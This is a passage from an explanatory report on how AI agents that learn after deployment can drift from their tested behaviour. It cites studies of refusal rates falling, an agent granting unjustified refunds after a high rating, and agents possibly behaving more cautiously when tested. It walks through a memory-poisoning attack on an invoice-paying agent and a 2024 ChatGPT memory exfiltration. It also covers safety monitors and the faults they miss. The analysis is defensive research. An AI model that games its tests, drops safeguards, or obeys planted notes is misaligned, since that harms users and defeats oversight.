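2. A system that learns in use becomes different from the one that evaluators tested.
3. Learning can alter the behaviour that the test measured.

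If all three hold, the result becomes weaker evidence as the system learns. The Initiative illustrates this with CodeBot, an imaginary coding assistant that refuses to write malware in testing. After release, its weights update whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Some users are security professionals with a legitimate need for such code, and they object to the refusals. If CodeBot learns from what satisfies users, it will gradually refuse less, even though nobody has attacked it. It might also learn to recognise tests and behave more cautiously during them.

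The first premise is also true of fixed systems, whose test results can go out of date. When the hinge supplier switches from cents to dollars, an old accuracy figure becomes less useful even for an agent that has learned nothing. If the agent does learn, its own changes can also make the figure less useful.

The second premise is the easiest to dispute. The Initiative itself says that continual learning at scale hasn't reached the leading models, and *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* agrees that no frontier model updates its weights during use. Cursor did release new weights every few hours, but it tested each checkpoint first. On this view, the argument is mostly about future products.

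However, an agent's notes and instructions can change even when its weights are frozen. The Initiative treats memory as a separate case because a harmful document is easy to delete, but the original test doesn't cover how the accounts agent behaves with 200 notes in its store. The second premise therefore holds for any agent whose notes or instructions persist.

Researchers have tested the third premise in experiments since 2025. Behaviour can also change for the better. If the accounts agent learns to question changes to bank details, it becomes safer than its January result suggests. An outdated test is therefore a reason to test again, but doesn't by itself show that the agent has become dangerous.

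### Safety behaviour can weaken through ordinary work

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses "misevolution" for self-improvement that goes wrong in unintended ways. In one experiment, a coding agent worked on ordinary software problems for three rounds and wrote down strategies from its attempts, with no change to the model's weights. In a separate test of harmful coding requests, it refused 99.4% before this work and 54.4% with the strategies in its context. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

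Shao and colleagues found similar problems when other parts of a system changed:

- Weights: every model that trained on data it had generated itself became less safe. A computer-use agent that had avoided phishing websites began to click on them.
- Tools: agents wrote small programs for one task and reused them in another where they were unsafe. On average, this happened in 65.5% of 25 test cases. For example, a program that unpacks archives might not check whether a malicious archive writes files outside the intended folder.
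- Workflow: an automated search for a better coding workflow cut refusals from 36.3% to 5.6%. The new workflow simply generated three answers and combined them into one, but for harmful requests it tended to favour the most detailed answer.

Self-training weakened safety gradually, whereas a single event stored in the agent's memory could have a large effect. In a simulated customer service job lasting 100 rounds, the agent's behaviour stayed stable until round 60 and then suddenly got worse. According to the logs, it had recently granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and come to associate refunds with high ratings. The size of the drop is uncertain because there were only ten test questions at each stage, but the logs make the cause fairly clear.

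Any extra text might weaken refusals by making the context longer. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* with ReasoningBank, the method that saves short lessons from past tasks. They compared agents given lessons learned only from harmless tasks with agents given extra instructions of the same length. The table shows the share of harmful requests that agents carried out in a web browser.

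| Model | Before learning | With learned lessons | With other text of the same length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The content of the lessons therefore caused most of the increase. Zhao and colleagues explain that lessons from harmless tasks describe how to get things done and contain little about when to refuse. Steps for lighting a flame, for example, are fine in a cooking task but dangerous in some others. Giving the agent more lessons at once made it less safe, and its safety did not recover in runs of more than 800 steps.

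Storing examples of refusals reduced the harm, but the agent then completed fewer harmless tasks. An accounts agent with many notes about fraud might similarly delay legitimate invoices.

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared personal assistants that could change their own instructions, memory procedures or tools with counterparts that did the same tasks but couldn't change themselves. The self-changing agents completed more of the later tasks (47.2% against 35.7%), but they behaved unsafely in 316 of 720 safety tests, while their counterparts never did. One agent, for instance, built a tool that hid private details only when the agent specifically told it to.

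The zero is partly a product of the method. Das and colleagues started from tests that the unchanging agent passed and revised them to find ones where only the self-changing agent failed. Across every version of the tests they tried, the self-changing agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 times (32%) and the unchanging agents 833 times (24%). This difference is much smaller, though still too large to be chance. Even these tests deliberately put agents in difficult situations, so the failure rate in ordinary work should be lower.

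None of the three studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may be better at ignoring bad lessons. But they do show that an agent can become less safe as it learns useful things, even with no attacker and no change to its weights. A company that tests only whether its agent has become more productive could miss the decline in safety.

### Planted memories

An ordinary prompt injection affects the session in which the agent reads it. If the text gets the agent to save a note, the attack can continue in later sessions, a technique called memory poisoning. It might work on the accounts agent as follows:

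1. A criminal sends an invoice with hidden text claiming that a certain supplier's invoices no longer need a purchase order.
2. The agent doesn't pay this invoice, but saves the claim as a note about the supplier.
3. A clerk recognises the invoice as fake and deletes it.
4. A month later, the criminal sends a second invoice with no hidden text. The harness loads the note, and the agent pays without looking for an order.

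A filter that scans the second invoice for malicious instructions will find none. The log of that session won't contain the original attack either, so an investigator has to trace the note back to the session that created it. If several agents share a store of notes, one planted note can affect all of them.

Security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated a similar attack on ChatGPT in 2024. Malicious content planted an instruction in the chatbot's stored memories that made its Mac app send the user's later conversations to an outside server. OpenAI then closed the route used to send the data. Das and colleagues also cite research in which attackers poisoned an agent's memory through normal interaction.

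The company could require the harness to record where every note came from and to prevent text in outside documents from creating notes. But that ban would also block the useful note that the hinge supplier quotes in cents, which began with an invoice. A more practical rule would let the agent save notes about formats but require a clerk to approve any note that affects whether the company pays or whom it pays.

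### Tay

Users can teach a system bad behaviour, and Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the usual example. Microsoft released it on Twitter in March 2016 and took it offline within a day, after it posted racist and other offensive messages. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability.

Tay is weaker evidence about learning than people often assume. In some of its worst posts, it was repeating users' words at their request, which requires no lasting change in a model. Other offensive posts were not simple repetition, but Microsoft didn't publish a detailed account of how Tay's model changed, so it is unclear how much Tay learned from the attack.

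### How easily can a company undo a change?

A company can undo some changes in seconds, but it would have to retrain a model to undo others. The table applies only if the company has kept earlier versions.

| What changed | How to undo it | What the company loses | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A note | Delete it | Only that lesson | Other notes or instructions based on it |
| Instructions or tools | Restore an earlier version | Every later improvement to them | Notes the agent saved while using the bad version |
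| A private adapter | Remove it or load an earlier one | What the adapter learned since then | Copies, or a model that has absorbed the adapter |
| The model's weights | Return to an earlier checkpoint | All later training, good and bad | Anything the model learned before that checkpoint |

To choose an earlier version, the company has to know when the problem began. If it has 100 saved versions and the fault persisted once it appeared, it can test the middle one, discard half the candidates and repeat. This finds the first faulty version in at most seven rounds. But if the fault first appeared in version 60, going back to version 59 also discards everything useful from the 41 versions after it.

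Removing one customer's data from weights is harder still. In the toy accounts model with a single weight, one screw invoice moves the weight from 0.010 to 0.505, and a hinge invoice then moves it to about 0.258. To remove the screw invoice's effect exactly, the company must reset the weight to 0.010 and train on the hinge invoice again. With a large model and millions of later examples, this could take a great deal of computation. Training the model not to repeat the data takes less, but may only hide the data.

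Even after deleting a planted note, the company still has to recover any payments the agent made because of it.

### Changes planned in advance under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act has rules for high-risk systems that continue to learn. It treats a system as high-risk if it serves certain sensitive purposes, such as recruitment, or is part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices. An agent that only pays invoices probably isn't high-risk, but one that ranks job applicants generally is.

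Before a high-risk system goes on sale, it must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. If someone later makes a "substantial modification", the law treats the result as a new system that needs a new assessment. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), explains that a modification is substantial if the first assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance or changes the system's intended purpose.

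According to *Recital 128* of the Act, as published by the European Commission, changes in a system that continues to "learn" are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance and the assessment covered them. A provider can't list in advance every sentence an agent will write into its own instructions, but it could specify which files the agent may edit and which tests each edit must pass. It is uncertain whether regulators would accept such a plan.

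CERRE describes several borderline cases. A company might retrain its recruitment system on the past year's applications and find that the system's accuracy has shifted between demographic groups, or the seller might replace the underlying model with a newer one. CERRE says new tools and revised instructions could also affect compliance, so an agent with frozen weights isn't automatically exempt. A customer who makes a substantial modification takes on the provider's legal duties. In June 2026, the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on which modifications count as substantial.

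Changing one system can also cause problems in another. In one of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one system to estimate patients' risk before surgery and another to raise an alarm if they deteriorate afterwards. A planned update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients. But the second system uses those risk scores to set its alarm thresholds, so it may become less reliable even though nobody has changed it.

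The Act's amended text, in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also requires risk management throughout a system's life, logs that help identify substantial modifications, and instructions that tell customers about any changes planned in advance. A buyer could use those instructions to check a seller's claim of continuous learning.

Most of these requirements don't apply yet. The rules for sensitive uses such as recruitment take effect on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), cites delays in preparing technical standards and national arrangements.

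### Change plans for medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar system for medical devices. In December 2022, Congress gave it explicit authority to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. If a later update follows the plan, the manufacturer doesn't need a new authorisation.

The FDA's December 2024 guidance on AI devices recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. For example, the maker of software that reads chest scans might plan to retrain it for a new brand of scanner. The plan would specify the test images and the accuracy the new version must reach. If the new version fell short, the maker couldn't release it under the plan.

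A plan can cover both automatic updates and updates that engineers make and release by hand, so an approved plan does not show that a device learns continuously. In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA described the AI devices it had authorised by then as typically "locked", meaning that the same input always gives the same result. It is harder to tell whether any device authorised since then learns continuously, because the FDA's public list of AI devices names the products and their makers but does not describe how the products learn.

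The EU and FDA systems both suit planned retraining better than open-ended learning, because a manufacturer can specify in advance how it will test a new scanner but not what an agent will learn from next month's customers.

### Limits, logs and retests

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests keeping a deployed model within some measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested. The difficulty is choosing what to measure, because a small change can do a lot of damage. Yu and colleagues show this mathematically for a system that starts at its best setting for old tasks. A small update of size η in direction g increases the error on those tasks by approximately:

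½ × η² × gᵀHg

Here H describes how sharply the error rises in each direction. If gᵀHg is 100 in one direction and 1 in another, an update of size 0.1 adds 0.5 to the error in the first and only 0.005 in the second. The formula applies to weights, but a small edit to text can also have a large effect, such as deleting the word "not" from "do not pay without an order". It is therefore more useful to limit the agent's behaviour than the size of each change, for example by suspending the accounts agent if it pays more than one of 200 test invoices it should reject.

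Update logs help a company find and reverse a bad change, as the refund experiment shows. The log should contain the old and new text, the task that prompted the change, and the time. But several notes may have contributed to a mistake. Das and colleagues point out that their comparison measures the effect of the learning process as a whole. To show that a particular note caused a mistake, a tester would need to compare two agents that differ only in that note.

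If the company retests only once a month, a harmful lesson could go unnoticed for weeks, so it might also retest after any change to instructions about payments. The Initiative warns that a system could learn from the tests themselves. SEABench avoids this by switching off learning during safety tests and never showing the agent its safety scores.

Harmful changes can get through even when each update is tested first. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), safeguards cut the rate of harmful updates from 12.4% to 6.2%, but the rate of missed improvements rose from zero to 16.5%. The selection tests agreed with results on new tasks only about 56% of the time. If each update had an independent 6.2% chance of being harmful, there would be about a 72% chance of at least one harmful change in 20 updates. The worst failures were concentrated in a few runs, so a typical agent might do better than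 this. These figures measure general performance, and a company would need separate tests for safety.

Instructions to the model help somewhat. When Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules, its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. Das and colleagues built a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning before the agent acts. It caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. The monitor caught about 90% of the failures that came from changed instructions or memory, but only 54.8% of those from changed tools, because the reasoning can look harmless when the fault is inside the tool. It also needs access to the model's reasoning, which some providers hide.

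The most dependable remedy available now is to prevent the agent from changing some parts of the system. The Initiative proposes separating stable parts from changeable ones, but notes that a model's weights can't be divided this way because the same numbers encode both its skills and its safety training. The harness is easier to divide. The accounts agent could edit its notes on invoice formats, while ordinary code enforces the payment limit and requires an order for every payment. A protected paragraph in the instructions would not be enough, because Das and colleagues found that a newly learned "always" rule often took priority over the original safety text. The separation also prevents some useful learning. If the $10,000 limit becomes too low as the company grows, a person will have to raise it, even if the agent has handled many large payments correctly.
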